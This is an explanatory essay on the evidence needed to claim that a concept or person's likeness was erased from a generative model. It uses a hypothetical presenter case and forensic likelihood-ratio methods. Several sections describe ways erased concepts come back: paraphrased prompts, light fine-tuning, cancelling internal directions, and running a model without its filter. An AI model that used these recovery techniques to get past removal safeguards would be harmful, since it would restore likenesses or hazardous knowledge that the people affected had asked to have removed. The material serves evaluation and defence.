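# Statistical standards of evidence for claiming that a concept or identity was removed from a model

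## What is removed, and how success is usually measured

A generative model is a computer program that produces new images, text or sound after training on a large collection of examples. An image model trained on captioned pictures from the web can usually draw well-known people, film characters, nudity and violence, and imitate living artists. Some of these abilities are unwelcome to the person depicted, the artist or the developer. Deleting the offending examples and retraining a large model from the beginning costs too much, so most of the methods in *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) edit the finished model instead, and the developer then reports that the concept is gone.

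Evidence that a concept or identity was removed from a model nearly always comes from prompting the edited model for it many times and counting how often it still appears. How strongly a low count supports the claim depends on how the model produces its outputs and on how the edit changed the model.

### From prompt to output

Most image models in the removal literature are diffusion models. To train one, developers add random noise to pictures in small steps until only noise is left, and train a network (the denoiser) to predict the noise at each step. Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026), in *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, describe how the trained model generates an image from a user's prompt. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, which are lists of numbers. The program generates a block of random noise, and the denoiser, guided by the vectors, removes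 the noise a little at a time. A decoder turns the result into pixels.

The prompt influences the image through cross-attention, which *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) calls essential to concept removal. At each step of generation, the network compares every region of the unfinished image with every word of the prompt and adds information from the words that match best. Two tables of weights, the key and value matrices, convert the words into the form this process uses. Many removal methods change little else.

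The starting noise depends on a number called the seed. The same prompt and seed give the same picture, and a new seed gives a different one. So whether the model can still draw her is a question of probability. The *leak rate*, which can't be observed directly, is the true probability that an output shows the removed thing, under a stated way of sampling prompts and seeds.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Most tests of removal in language models use greedy decoding because it is repeatable, but it can hide a leak. If the first token of a sensitive answer is only the second most probable, greedy decoding never picks it, though repeated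 sampling eventually will. *Leak@k* (2025) illustrates how the rest of the sensitive answer becomes much more probable after one such token.

### Four ways to remove a concept

The person, style or object that the developer wants gone is the *target*.

Fine-tuning resumes training for a short while with a new goal. Erased Stable Diffusion, an early and much-copied method, steers the model's predictions away from the target. Concept Ablation, in the summary given by *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026), maps the target onto something generic. Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone and colleagues (2026), in *PIU*, do both at once for faces. Their image model, Arc2Face, takes a numerical description of a face where other models take a free prompt. They choose a stand-in person and retrain the denoiser so that, on receiving the target's face $c_f$, it predicts

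$$\epsilon(c_a) - \eta\,[\epsilon(c_f) - \epsilon(c_a)],$$

where $\epsilon(c)$ is the old model's prediction for face $c$, $c_a$ is the stand-in's face, and $\eta$ sets how hard to push away from the target. A second term in the training goal holds everybody else in place. It is badly needed: in a trial without it, other people's images lost much of their likeness to those people (a fall from 0.73 to 0.41 on the similarity scale explained below).

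A direct weight edit skips the training and solves for new weights. Take a key or value matrix $W$. Let $C_1$ hold the target's word vectors, $C_*$ those of a harmless substitute, and $C_0$ those of concepts worth keeping. Unified Concept Editing, the standard example, looks for the change $\Delta$ that makes

$$\|(W+\Delta)C_1 - WC_*\|^2 + \|(W+\Delta)C_0 - WC_0\|^2$$

as small as possible. The first term sends the target's name to where the substitute's name used to lead, and the second leaves the other words alone. A formula gives the answer, so the edit is very fast. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, who rotate the matrix instead of adding to it, erase 100 concepts in 4.3 seconds. What such an edit changes is the route from the word to the picture. Most of the network that does the drawing keeps its old weights.

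Steering at generation time changes the output as it is produced, without changing any weights. Safe Latent Diffusion, an image method, shifts the denoiser's prediction away from a named concept. For language models that reason in writing before they answer, *REDaCT* (2026) describes a detector that checks the text sentence by sentence. When the detector finds a leak, the program returns to the last clean sentence, appends a learned vector that pushes towards a coherent refusal, and generates again. Sun and colleagues say the drawback of all steering methods is that they can be bypassed, since anyone who can run the model without the steering has the original model.

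An output filter is a separate classifier that inspects the finished image or text and withholds it if it finds the target. Kong and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Data Redaction from Conditional Generative Models*, give the standard objection that a developer who shares the weights can no longer control whether anybody runs the filter. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, add that a filter for Spider-Man has to recognise Spider-Man, so a product that relies on one probably still contains the information, even if the model inside it does not.

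### Unlearning, concept erasure and redaction

The meaning of *unlearning* is unsettled. It originally meant bringing a model to the state it would be in had it never seen certain training records. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines exact unlearning as producing a model that follows the same distribution as models trained from scratch on the remaining data. Approximate unlearning requires only that the model be close to a retrained one, in its weights or its behaviour. With generative models, the term came to include suppressing outputs, a change that Bogen and colleagues trace and regret. In this wider sense, unlearning is any change to a trained model that removes the influence of chosen training data or the ability to produce chosen content.

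*Concept erasure* is unlearning aimed at a concept, such as a style, an object or a person's likeness, instead of at particular training records. Xie and colleagues, however, reserve "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of training samples and treat erasure as a separate enterprise. *Redaction* means stopping a model or a text from revealing chosen content, whether or not the underlying knowledge is removed. The content need not have been in the training data. *Data Redaction from Pre-trained GANs* (2022) allows for no overlap between the redacted content and the training data, and Kong and Chaudhuri redact voices from outside their speech model's training set.

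For language models, *SoK* (2025) separates methods meant to remove knowledge from methods meant only to suppress it. It presents suppression as the practical choice because true removal often means modifying every weight.

In practice, achieving one of the two aims does not guarantee the other. Bogen and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, an image model whose training data include no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, only personal photographs in which Mickey happens to appear. It can still draw Mickey Mouse on request, so excluding the protected pictures did not exclude the concept. Conversely, a working filter blocks the output but leaves the concept in the model.

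### What the usual scores count

A *judge* decides whether each output shows the target. The judge may be a face recogniser, a classifier, a language model or a panel of people. It misses the target in some outputs and marks it in others where it is absent. The share of outputs that the judge marks is the *flag rate*. A test measures the flag rate, but the quantity of interest is the leak rate, the share of outputs that actually show the target.

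Many judges work with embeddings. An embedding is a vector that a network assigns to a face, an image or a text, in such a way that similar things get vectors pointing in similar directions. ArcFace, a widely used face recogniser, describes each face with 512 numbers. To compare two embeddings $u$ and $v$, one computes the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

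which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Two different people need not score 0. Cancino Estrada and colleagues deliberately chose stand-ins whose similarity to the target was about 0.2.

The usual measures of success are these:

- Top-1 celebrity classification: the share of images for which a classifier ranks the target first among the people on its list.
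- Mean face similarity: the average cosine similarity between the generated faces and the target's reference face.
- Image-text similarity: the average cosine similarity between an image's embedding and that of a text, such as the prompt, usually with both from CLIP, a network that places pictures and captions in one space.
- Attack success rate: the share of deliberately searched-for inputs that still bring out the target.
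- Overlap with a known answer: for text, how much of a reference answer's wording reappears in the output.

Zeros are common on the first of these measures. In *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) compared ten removal methods on three celebrities. They used 150 prompts per celebrity, each naming the target beside another celebrity, and ran GIPHY's public celebrity detector on the images. Of the 30 scores, 14 are 0.00%. One method, SPM, scored 0.00% on Anna Kendrick and 58.00% on Elon Musk, so a zero for one person is poor evidence about another. An image also adds nothing to a top-1 score if the detector ranks the target second, however narrowly.

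A mean has the opposite weakness, because it can hide a few good likenesses. Cancino Estrada and colleagues removed 50 people one at a time, generated 25 images of each, and lowered the mean face similarity from 0.78 to 0.31. A batch with one image at 0.78 and 24 at 0.29 would also average 0.31. A moderate fall in the mean can also be weak evidence of removal. Unified Concept Editing, one of their comparison methods, lowered the mean to 0.59, but barely changed a second score based on whose average face each image is nearest to. That score was 0.99 for the unedited model and 1.00 after editing, while successful removal reached 89.

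Image-text similarity is the loosest of the five as a test of removal, because it falls both when the target disappears and when the picture fails to match the prompt for some other reason. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Unlearning*, list this confusion among the common misalignments between a score and its purpose. They make a similar criticism of text measures, since low overlap in wording may miss a paraphrased leak. The attack success rate is at least based on a deliberate search for the removed target, but it tends to rise as the searcher puts in more effort.

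A broken model can get an excellent score on any of these measures. When Shi and colleagues used a method called MACE to remove ten dog breeds at once, their classifier recognised the target breeds in 0.4% of images, but it recognised the breeds the model was meant to keep in only 1.5%. Careful studies therefore report both what the model has lost and what it can still do.

### P-values and confidence bounds, with a coin

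Suppose someone suspects that a coin is biased against heads, and ten tosses give no heads. The probability of this with a fair coin is 1 in 1,024, or about 0.001. This is a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, assuming some hypothesis is true (here, that the coin is fair). A small p-value is evidence against the hypothesis, but it is not the probability that the coin is fair, which also depends on how common biased coins are. It also does not measure how biased this coin is.

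If a coin lands heads with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no heads in ten tosses is $(1-p)^{10}$. Setting this to 0.05 gives $p \approx 0.26$, the 95% *upper confidence bound*. If many people repeated the study and computed the bound the same way, at least 95% of their bounds would lie above the true rate. Ten tosses without a head are therefore strong evidence against a fair coin, but they don't rule out a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time. After $n$ tosses with no heads, the bound is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$ once $n$ exceeds about 30.

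### An imagined case: "0% detected"

In a hypothetical example, a television presenter named Vera Holm finds that a company's text-to-image model draws her on request, so she asks the company to remove her. The company edits the model, then writes 30 prompts that contain her name, generates ten images from each, and runs a face recogniser over the 300 images. The recogniser marked 240 of 300 images as Holm before the edit and marks none afterwards, and the company reports "0% detected".

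If the edit had changed nothing, the recogniser would still find Holm in about 80% of images, and 300 misses in a row would be practically impossible. The p-value has more than 200 zeros after the decimal point, but it shows only that the edit had some effect. Holm wants to know whether the model still draws her, and for that the upper bound of 1% is more useful. This bound assumes that the 300 images are independent. Ten images from one prompt probably resemble each other, which makes 1% optimistic. At a rate of 1%, 100,000 requests like those in the test would produce about a thousand pictures that the recogniser marks as Holm.

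Even that bound covers only what this recogniser marks, on prompts that contain her name. Very different systems could produce the same zero. The model may have lost her face altogether. It may draw a slightly altered Holm whom her colleagues would recognise at once but the recogniser misses. It may draw a stranger when prompted with "Vera Holm" but still draw Holm when given a description of her programme, her hair and her studio. Or the company may have left the model unchanged and put a filter in front of it that uses the same face recogniser as the later test.

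## Stating the claim so that evidence can test it

"The model can no longer draw Vera Holm" could mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence. The *ordinary-use claim* is that the target rarely appears when people use the model normally. The *search claim* is that it stays rare when someone spends a stated amount of effort searching for inputs that produce it. The *recovery claim* is that someone with stated access to the weights cannot restore it. The *never-learned claim* is that the model behaves like one trained without the target.

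Nobody can test any of these until the company fills in the quantities. The wording below is an example, and other numbers would be just as reasonable.

| Claim | Wording for Holm's case | What would refute it | What could support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 images from typical requests show her | Clearly more than 1 in 1,000 in a sample of such requests | A sample whose upper confidence bound is below 1 in 1,000 |
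| Search | With 10,000 queries and no photograph of her, an expert finds no prompt that draws her more than one time in ten | One such prompt, checked on new seeds | A failed search of that size, using methods that do find people the model still draws |
| Recovery | With the weights, 20 photographs and a day of computing, nobody gets her back faster than a model that never learned her would learn her | A faster return in the edited model | Equally slow progress in both models, under several methods |
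| Never learned | Nobody can tell from the outputs whether this is the edited model or one trained without her | A test that tells them apart better than chance | Repeated failure of sensitive tests to do so |

### Ordinary use and deliberate search

A single picture of Holm in a test of 300 images would not refute a limit of 1 in 1,000, because a model exactly at the limit would produce at least one about 26% of the time. Five pictures in 1,000 images would be strong evidence against the claim, since a model at the limit would produce five or more only about 0.4% of the time. A test that found no pictures of her would need about 3,000 images to support the claim. These calculations assume independent images and a judge that makes no mistakes.

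A typical request is harder to define. Developers tend to test an edit with prompts similar to those they used to make it, which are the prompts on which it works best. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) finds that existing methods mainly suppress the particular training examples used for unlearning, with limited effect on paraphrases. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) describes the same weakness in image models, where a related prompt in different words can bring back an erased concept. Real users often paraphrase, so passing a test on the developer's own prompts does not establish even the ordinary-use claim.

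The ordinary-use claim can be true while the search claim is false. Suppose one request in 20,000 describes Holm's programme, hair and studio without naming her, and the model draws her every time. Her leak rate is then 1 in 20,000, well within the limit, but a determined searcher will probably find the description. If the searcher posts it online, people will start using it, and the ordinary-use claim may become false without any change to the model.

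A search claim has to state what the searcher could do. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) provides a usable template with two attackers. One can only send queries to a hosted model and read the replies, the other can download the edited weights, and both have limits on queries and computing. For image models, the claim should also state what the prompt may contain. Bogen and colleagues point out that users can reintroduce removed information themselves, and the model can then use it as if it had never been removed. If a model accepts photographs as input and the searcher supplies one of Holm, a good likeness in the output is poor evidence that the model retained her likeness. Holm may still object to the output, but she would then be objecting to the model's ability to work from a supplied photograph.

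### Recovery from the weights

Developers seldom test whether a removed concept can be recovered. According to *Erased but Recoverable*, researchers working on image models focus on whether the concept disappears and whether the rest of the model still works, and give little attention to later fine-tuning. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) examined Erased Stable Diffusion and Unified Concept Editing and found that light fine-tuning could bring erased concepts back with high visual fidelity, even when the leak rate had been low beforehand.

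An attacker can sometimes recover unlearned knowledge without changing a model's weights. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes such an attack by Lucki and colleagues on language models that had unlearned hazardous biology. By cancelling certain directions in a model's internal signals, they raised its score on a multiple-choice test to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before the unlearning. A behavioural test may not reveal that the knowledge is recoverable. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) audited 398 unlearned language models and measured how accessible the supposedly forgotten answers remained inside each. This internal measure predicted how readily the models recovered under further training, even among those that had passed the behavioural test.

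Recovery alone proves less than it seems to, however. Anyone who fine-tunes an image model on enough photographs of Holm will end up with a model that draws her, because it will have learned her afresh. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) therefore compares the unlearned model with a *reference model*, one trained without the target, and gives both the same retraining budget. Consistently faster recovery in the unlearned model is evidence of leftover information, while a high final score after unlimited retraining is not enough. If the edited model draws Holm after 50 training steps and the reference model needs 600, the edit left something behind. If both need 600, the experiment has found no sign of it. (The step counts are invented.)

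The access that a claim assumes an attacker has must also be realistic. *Dual-Space Smoothness* assumes that an attacker who downloads the edited weights does not have the original model. That is sensible for a company that never released the original. If the original is on the web, the assumption is unrealistic, because anyone who wants Holm's face can use the original instead.

The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) separates model-level claims, which cover the weights and what they can do, from system-level claims, which cover the whole product. If the company put a good filter in front of an unchanged model, the ordinary-use and search claims might both hold for its website, but the recovery claim would fail at once for anyone who had the weights and ran the model without the filter.

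### Behaving like a model that never learned

Hutson, Whitney and Conrad (2026), in *Forget Me Not?*, use the never-learned claim as the technical test of successful unlearning. A model can fail this test without ever producing the target. *On the Necessity of Output Distribution Reweighting for Effective Class Unlearning* (2025) shows this with image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories. The experimenters split a standard set of training pictures in two, so that whoever ran the test had no access to the unlearned classifier's training data. The test used only the classifier's outputs and a reference model trained on other pictures, and it was very effective at revealing that the classifier had once trained on the forgotten category.

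Side effects can also reveal that a model was edited. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes language models in which words from the forgotten material act as triggers, so that a harmless question containing one gets a worse answer. There is no reason to expect this in a model that was never trained on the material. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes edits that make the target less likely from edits that interfere with the model's internal guidance, and either kind could leave a recognisable trace.

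An edited model can also produce too few false matches to fit the never-learned claim. Suppose a model that never learned Holm responds to her name by drawing different strangers, and the recogniser mistakes 3 in 1,000 of them for her. About 30 such mistakes would then be normal in 10,000 images. An edited model with none clearly differs from a model that never learned her. Holm would probably welcome this result, but it is evidence against the never-learned claim.

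### Removing data and suppressing outputs

The never-learned claim can also be true when the ordinary-use claim is false. Bogen and colleagues base much of their argument on this possibility, and call removing training data and suppressing outputs "fundamentally different goals".

They argue that nobody can find the part of a network that holds a given photograph and cut it out, so reliable removal means taking records out of the training data and training again. This works only for records that somebody can list. Even then, a trained model combines what it learned from many records, and the result may resemble a record it was never trained on. In their simplest example, a model can still write a deleted telephone number because it was trained on plenty of others. If the prompt supplies everything except the last four digits, a model that picks those digits uniformly at random will produce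 the deleted number once in 10,000 tries on average.

In another, more troubling example, a developer retrains a model without one person's records. A user then enters that person's address and demographic details, and the model infers the person's health status from what it learned about similar people. The model discloses the information even though the deletion was perfect.

Deleting more training data does not solve the problem. A developer who removes every copyrighted picture of Spider-Man may leave pictures of people in Spider-Man costumes at Halloween. Removing everything to do with comic books, spiders, red and blue might work, but it would also remove a great deal that nobody wanted to lose. Holm's case has the same difficulty, since "trained without her" could exclude only her portraits, or also group photographs and crowd scenes where she is in the background. Anyone making the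 never-learned claim has to specify which. Training also involves chance. Bogen and colleagues note that two models trained on the same data can respond quite differently to the same prompt, so a difference from one reference model may be due to chance alone.

Suppression has the opposite gap, since the original records go on influencing the weights.

How far the two aims diverge surely depends on the target. Bogen and colleagues accept that removing data could make similar outputs less likely. Mickey Mouse is easy to reconstruct from holiday snaps, but the exact face of a minor television presenter is not, so deleting all of Holm's photographs would probably get rid of most of the likenesses. That is still a prediction about outputs, and somebody has to generate images to check it. What Holm should ask for depends on her complaint. If she objects that the company trained on her photographs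 without permission, she needs evidence that they were deleted, and no number of images without her likeness can replace it. If she objects to fake pictures of herself, she needs tests of the model's outputs rather than a certificate of deletion.

### What "can" asks for

Each of the four claims includes a limit, such as a rate, a budget or a kind of access, but "can no longer draw her" does not. Taken literally, it means that no prompt or seed will ever produce an image of her. Forensic scientists have long disputed a similar jump, from "these marks correspond closely" to "this gun and no other fired the bullet".

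The latest debate concerns ISO 21043-4 (*Forensic sciences — Part 4*, 2025), an international standard for interpreting observations in investigations and legal proceedings. It applies to all forensic disciplines, whether an opinion comes from human judgement or a statistical model. In an addendum to an earlier letter of criticism, Morrison, Biedermann and colleagues (2026) report that the European association of accreditation bodies revised its guidance to refer forensic scientists to the standard.

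Two of its clauses matter here. Clause 6.2 tells the examiner to compare how probable the observations are under competing propositions. The result is a *likelihood ratio*,

$$LR = \frac{P(\text{observations} \mid \text{first proposition})}{P(\text{observations} \mid \text{second proposition})}.$$

Clause 6.3 allows a categorical opinion, one that simply asserts a proposition, only when the examiner judges that it would be "impossible to obtain the observations if any alternative proposition were true". Clause 8.4.1 forbids the examiner from stating such an opinion as fact.

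Kotsoglou and Biedermann (2026), in *The Trojan Horse of 'Impossibility'*, think clause 6.3 undoes much of the good of clause 6.2. In their example, the marks on a crime-scene bullet correspond to those on test bullets from a suspect's gun. Under clause 6.2, the examiner reports how strongly the marks support the claim that this gun, rather than another, fired the bullet. Under clause 6.3, the examiner may also name the gun as the source, which means ruling out every other gun that could have fired the bullet.

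No examiner can do that by inspection. Kotsoglou and Biedermann argue that in practice the examiner considers and rules out a set of relevant alternatives, and dismisses all the others without saying so. If $H$ is the full set of possibilities and $SRA$ the set of relevant alternatives, the dismissed set is $H \setminus SRA$. This set is usually enormous, and in many cases the suspect's gun is the only one that anyone properly examined.

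The standard also doesn't specify how many alternatives count as relevant. Kotsoglou and Biedermann hold that this depends on what is at stake and how much effort the case deserves, which are value judgements for a court. An examiner who declares the alternatives impossible therefore makes that judgement for the court and presents it as a finding. They also doubt that "impossible" has any suitable meaning. Even absurd scenarios are logically possible, and calling the alternatives empirically impossible goes beyond what anyone has observed. If the word only means "very unlikely", the examiner should report a likelihood ratio.

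One reply is that clause 6.3 merely describes an extreme case of clause 6.2. If the observations have probability zero under every alternative, the ratio has a denominator of zero and is infinite, and the categorical opinion follows. Kotsoglou and Biedermann accept the logic but object that examiners cannot show that the probability is zero, except in a closed set, where they can check every possible source. Even then, examiners must assume that they made no errors. A second reply is that clause 6.3 sets such a high bar that it would prevent nearly all categorical opinions about source if properly applied. Kotsoglou and Biedermann find this idealistic because the test is the examiner's own judgement, which is open to bias, as they note by citing *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* (Morrison, Elliot and colleagues, 2025).

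The objection looks right for bullets and fingermarks. The zero-denominator reply is correct about what a categorical opinion would require, but nobody can show they have met that requirement, so it offers little protection when the person applying it also wants to give the opinion.

### Complete removal as a categorical opinion

Neither the standard nor its critics discuss generative models, so what follows is an analogy and not their view.

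The first proposition is that the edited model never draws Holm, and the second is that it draws her at some rate $p$. None of the company's 300 images shows her. This result is certain if the model never draws her, and has probability $(1-p)^{300}$ if it draws her at rate $p$, again assuming independent images and a perfect judge.

| Leak rate under the alternative | Probability of 300 clean images | Likelihood ratio in favour of "never" |
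|---|---|---|
| 80% (the edit did nothing) | about $10^{-210}$ | about $10^{210}$ |
| 1% | 0.05 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 0.74 | 1.35 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.03 |

The 300 images barely distinguish "never" from "once in a thousand". A larger test has the same problem at lower leak rates. A million clean images would still favour "never" over a rate of one in ten million by a factor of only 1.1. However many images the company generates, a clean result would still be likely under some small leak rate, so the test can't rule out every alternative to "never".

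On the zero-denominator reading, no sample can justify "the model can no longer draw her". The company would need another kind of argument, such as a mathematical proof or a complete check of a closed set. If a greeting-card app offered 40 fixed prompts and 1,000 seeds, someone could generate and inspect all 40,000 pictures. That would come close to justifying "this app cannot draw her", though the inspector could still make mistakes. A complete check is infeasible for an open prompt box, because a vocabulary of a thousand words already allows $10^{30}$ ten-word prompts.

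Kotsoglou and Biedermann's distinction between the two sets is useful even to a company that makes no categorical claim. By testing only prompts that contain Holm's name, the company silently dismissed descriptions of her, misspellings, other languages and everything an attacker could do with the weights. It could easily list these omissions. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* has a suitably strict rule for untested cases: a claim is unsupported where tests are missing, and a passed test supports removal only for the paths, conditions and times it covered.

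The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), official guidance for England and Wales, sets a softer standard. It allows a categorical opinion that excludes any "plausible alternative", provided the report makes clear that it is an opinion and indicates its uncertainty. The company's test does not meet even this standard. Erased concepts have come back under reworded prompts often enough that a leak through a description of Holm is plausible, and the company did not look for one.

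Clause 6.3 is far easier to satisfy for an opinion that the claim is false. The claim is that the model cannot draw Holm, so one picture of her would justify a categorical opinion against it. A defender of the claim could only dispute the picture, for instance by arguing that it shows a stranger who looks like her.

The Regulator's guidance also distinguishes facts from opinions, and the distinction applies to the company's report. "I found none of the material" is a fact, but "None of the material was present" is not necessarily one. Similarly, "the recogniser marked none of these 300 images" is a fact, while "the model can no longer draw her" is an opinion. The guidance advises against a purely factual report when readers must draw an inference to use it. Holm must draw one, because she cares about the pictures other people will make next year, and the 300 test images matter to her only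 as evidence about those.

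## Weighing a resemblance with a likelihood ratio

In the imagined case, Vera Holm now tries the edited model. She describes her programme, her hair and her studio without typing her name, and one of the pictures shows a woman who looks rather like her. A face recogniser compares the picture with a reference photograph of Holm and returns a similarity of 0.30. Holm thinks the picture shows her, while the company thinks it shows a stranger.

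A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a resemblance of 0.30 supports either side. That information is lost when a judge only compares 0.30 with a threshold and answers yes or no.

### Why the examiner leaves out the prior odds

Let $H$ be the proposition that the picture shows Holm, $S$ the proposition that it shows somebody else, and $E$ the evidence, which here is the score. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives

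$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}, \qquad P(S \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid S)\,P(S)}{P(E)}.$$

Dividing the left equation by the right one cancels $P(E)$ and leaves the odds form of the rule:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(S \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid S)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(S)}.$$

The last fraction is the prior odds, or how much more probable $H$ seemed than $S$ before anyone saw the score. The fraction before it is the likelihood ratio that examiners should provide under ISO 21043-4. Multiplying them gives the posterior odds.

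People who start from different prior odds can accept the same ratio and still disagree. Given a ratio of 100, someone who began at odds of 1 to 1,000 should move to 1 to 10, and someone who began at even odds should move to 100 to 1. Only the second person should conclude that the picture is 99% likely to show Holm. Reading a ratio of 100 as a 99% probability regardless of the prior odds is one form of the prosecutor's fallacy.

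Forensic scientists therefore report only the ratio. The usual reason is that examiners lack the information they would need to set prior odds in a real case (Neumann and Ausdemore, 2019, *Defence Against the Modern Arts*). Setting those odds is also the decision-maker's role. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) reflects this in its notation, where the decision-maker's posterior odds equal the expert's ratio times the decision-maker's own prior odds. If the examiner had already allowed for the company's poor record with other removals, and Holm's lawyer then raised it, the court would count it twice.

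### From a similarity score to a ratio

A recogniser's score is not a likelihood ratio. Jacquet and Champod (2020), in *Automated face recognition in forensic science*, review how to turn one into the other. The examiner collects pairs of pictures that show the same person and runs the recogniser on each pair, then does the same with pairs that show different people. This gives two piles of scores. The examiner fits a smooth curve to each pile and reads off the height of both curves at the score in the case:

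$$LR(s) = \frac{f(s \mid \text{same person})}{f(s \mid \text{different people})}.$$

These heights are probability densities, which, unlike probabilities, can exceed 1. The ratio of two densities still works in Bayes' rule as a ratio of probabilities does.

Suppose that pictures of Holm score 0.60 on average against her reference photograph, with a standard deviation of 0.12, and that randomly chosen other people score 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.08. (All the score distributions for Holm are invented.) If both curves are normal, each has the density

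$$f(s) = \frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-(s-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. A score of 0.30 is 2.5 standard deviations below Holm's mean, where her curve has a height of 0.146. It is a little over three standard deviations above the strangers' mean, where their curve has a height of 0.038. The ratio is about 3.9, which is weak support for Holm.

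The same score of 0.30 looks much better when judged against a threshold. To hold the false match rate at 1%, the examiner sets the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the strangers' mean, at 0.236, and 0.30 passes easily. But a score of exactly 0.236 would also pass, and its ratio is only 0.10. A stranger is ten times as likely as Holm to produce that score, because nearly all of her pictures score far higher. The ratio reaches 1 only at a score of 0.277. The threshold is based only on strangers' scores, so it doesn't reflect how rarely Holm scores as low as 0.236.

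At a high score of 0.50, the same two curves give a ratio of 3.5 million, which nobody should report. It depends on the shape of the strangers' curve more than five standard deviations from its mean, where the examiner almost certainly has no data. *From specific-source feature-based to common-source score-based likelihood-ratio systems* (Vergeer, 2023) gives a rule of thumb that justifying ratios between 1/100 and 1,000 takes roughly 100 same-source scores and 1,000 different-source scores. Beyond that range, the examiner should cap the ratio.

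### Which strangers?

The strangers' curve came from people picked at random, but the picture came from a prompt that describes Holm. A model that follows the prompt will draw a woman of about her age with her hair and her kind of studio, even if it holds no information about Holm herself. Suppose that people who fit the description score 0.15 on average against her photograph, with a standard deviation of 0.10. At 0.30 their curve has a height of 1.30, which lowers the ratio from mild support for Holm to about 0.11, or about nine to one in favor of a stranger.

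| Score | Ratio against random others | Ratio against people who fit the description |
|---|---|---|
| 0.236 | 0.10 | 0.012 |
| 0.30 | 3.9 | 0.11 |
| 0.40 | 2,400 | 4.7 |
| 0.50 | 3.5 million (beyond the data) | 270 |

Both columns are correct, but they test different claims. In forensic science, the *relevant population* is the set of people who might be in the picture if the target is not. According to Jacquet and Champod, the opposing party's account determines who belongs in it. If the defence says that the picture shows some other person, male or female, the population must include both sexes, even if the examiner is sure that the picture shows a woman. In Holm's case, nobody has made the claim that the left-hand column tests. The company will presumably argue that the model drew an ordinary woman who fits the prompt, and the right-hand column tests that argument.

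The comparison pictures must also resemble the picture in dispute. Morrison (2021), in *In the context of forensic casework, are there meaningful metrics*, describes a case in which the questioned recordings were made covertly in a car and the speakers had West Yorkshire accents. The system was calibrated on clean recordings of standard southern British English. No amount of testing on similar clean recordings would have exposed the mistake, so the examiner must judge which data are suitable, and disclose and defend that choice.

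Likelihood ratios based on a mixed population can be wrong for some ancestry groups, even when the population is large. Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, generated 4,991 synthetic people in 18 ancestry groups and tested eight face recognisers on them. The groups hardly differed on passport photographs but differed a great deal on simulated surveillance pictures and video. When the same conversion from score to ratio was used for everybody, Indonesian faces received ratios about twice as high as they should have been, relative to the average group, and Northern European faces about 0.4 times as high. Real faces showed a bias in broadly the same direction, about as large in one collection and much smaller in another with better pictures. If Holm is of northern European descent, a ratio from a mixed population would probably understate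 the evidence that the model still draws her.

### Grading the ratios

An examiner can check a method that produces ratios by running it on cases with known answers. The usual summary is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or $C_{llr}$. With $N_H$ test cases that show the target and $N_S$ that do not,

$$C_{llr} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{N_H}\sum_{i=1}^{N_H}\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{1}{LR_i}\right) + \frac{1}{N_S}\sum_{j=1}^{N_S}\log_2(1+LR_j)\right].$$

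Each case adds a penalty that is small when the ratio strongly supports the truth and large when it strongly supports the opposite. A perfect method scores 0, and a method that always returns a ratio of 1 scores 1, because every penalty is then $\log_2 2$.

Of six invented cases, three show Holm and receive ratios of 100, 10 and 0.5, with penalties of 0.014, 0.138 and 1.585. The other three show other people and receive ratios of 0.01, 0.2 and 2, with penalties of 0.014, 0.263 and 1.585. The average penalties for the two groups are 0.579 and 0.621, so $C_{llr}$ is 0.60. Most of it comes from the two misleading ratios, 0.5 and 2. If the ratio of 2 had been 2,000, $C_{llr}$ would be 2.16, which is worse than having no method at all.

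The cost has a *discrimination* part, which depends on whether pictures of the target get higher ratios than pictures of other people, and a *calibration* part, which depends on the size of the ratios given their order. To separate them, analysts use the pool adjacent violators algorithm, which replaces the ratios with the values that give the lowest cost without reversing their order. In the example, only the target's 0.5 and the stranger's 2 are in the wrong order. The algorithm changes both to 1, the two lower ratios to zero, and the two higher ones to infinity. Recomputing the cost gives 0.33, which is the discrimination part, and the remaining 0.27 is the calibration part.

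Those zeros and infinities show why Morrison distrusts the calibration part. The algorithm fits its new values to the same cases used to score them, so there is always some improvement. Morrison argues that once a method has been properly calibrated, this part mostly measures overfitting and chance differences between data sets. The objection doesn't apply to the total cost. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) points out that good calibration alone is also worth little, since ratios can be perfectly calibrated and still carry no information. The method that always returns 1 is an example.

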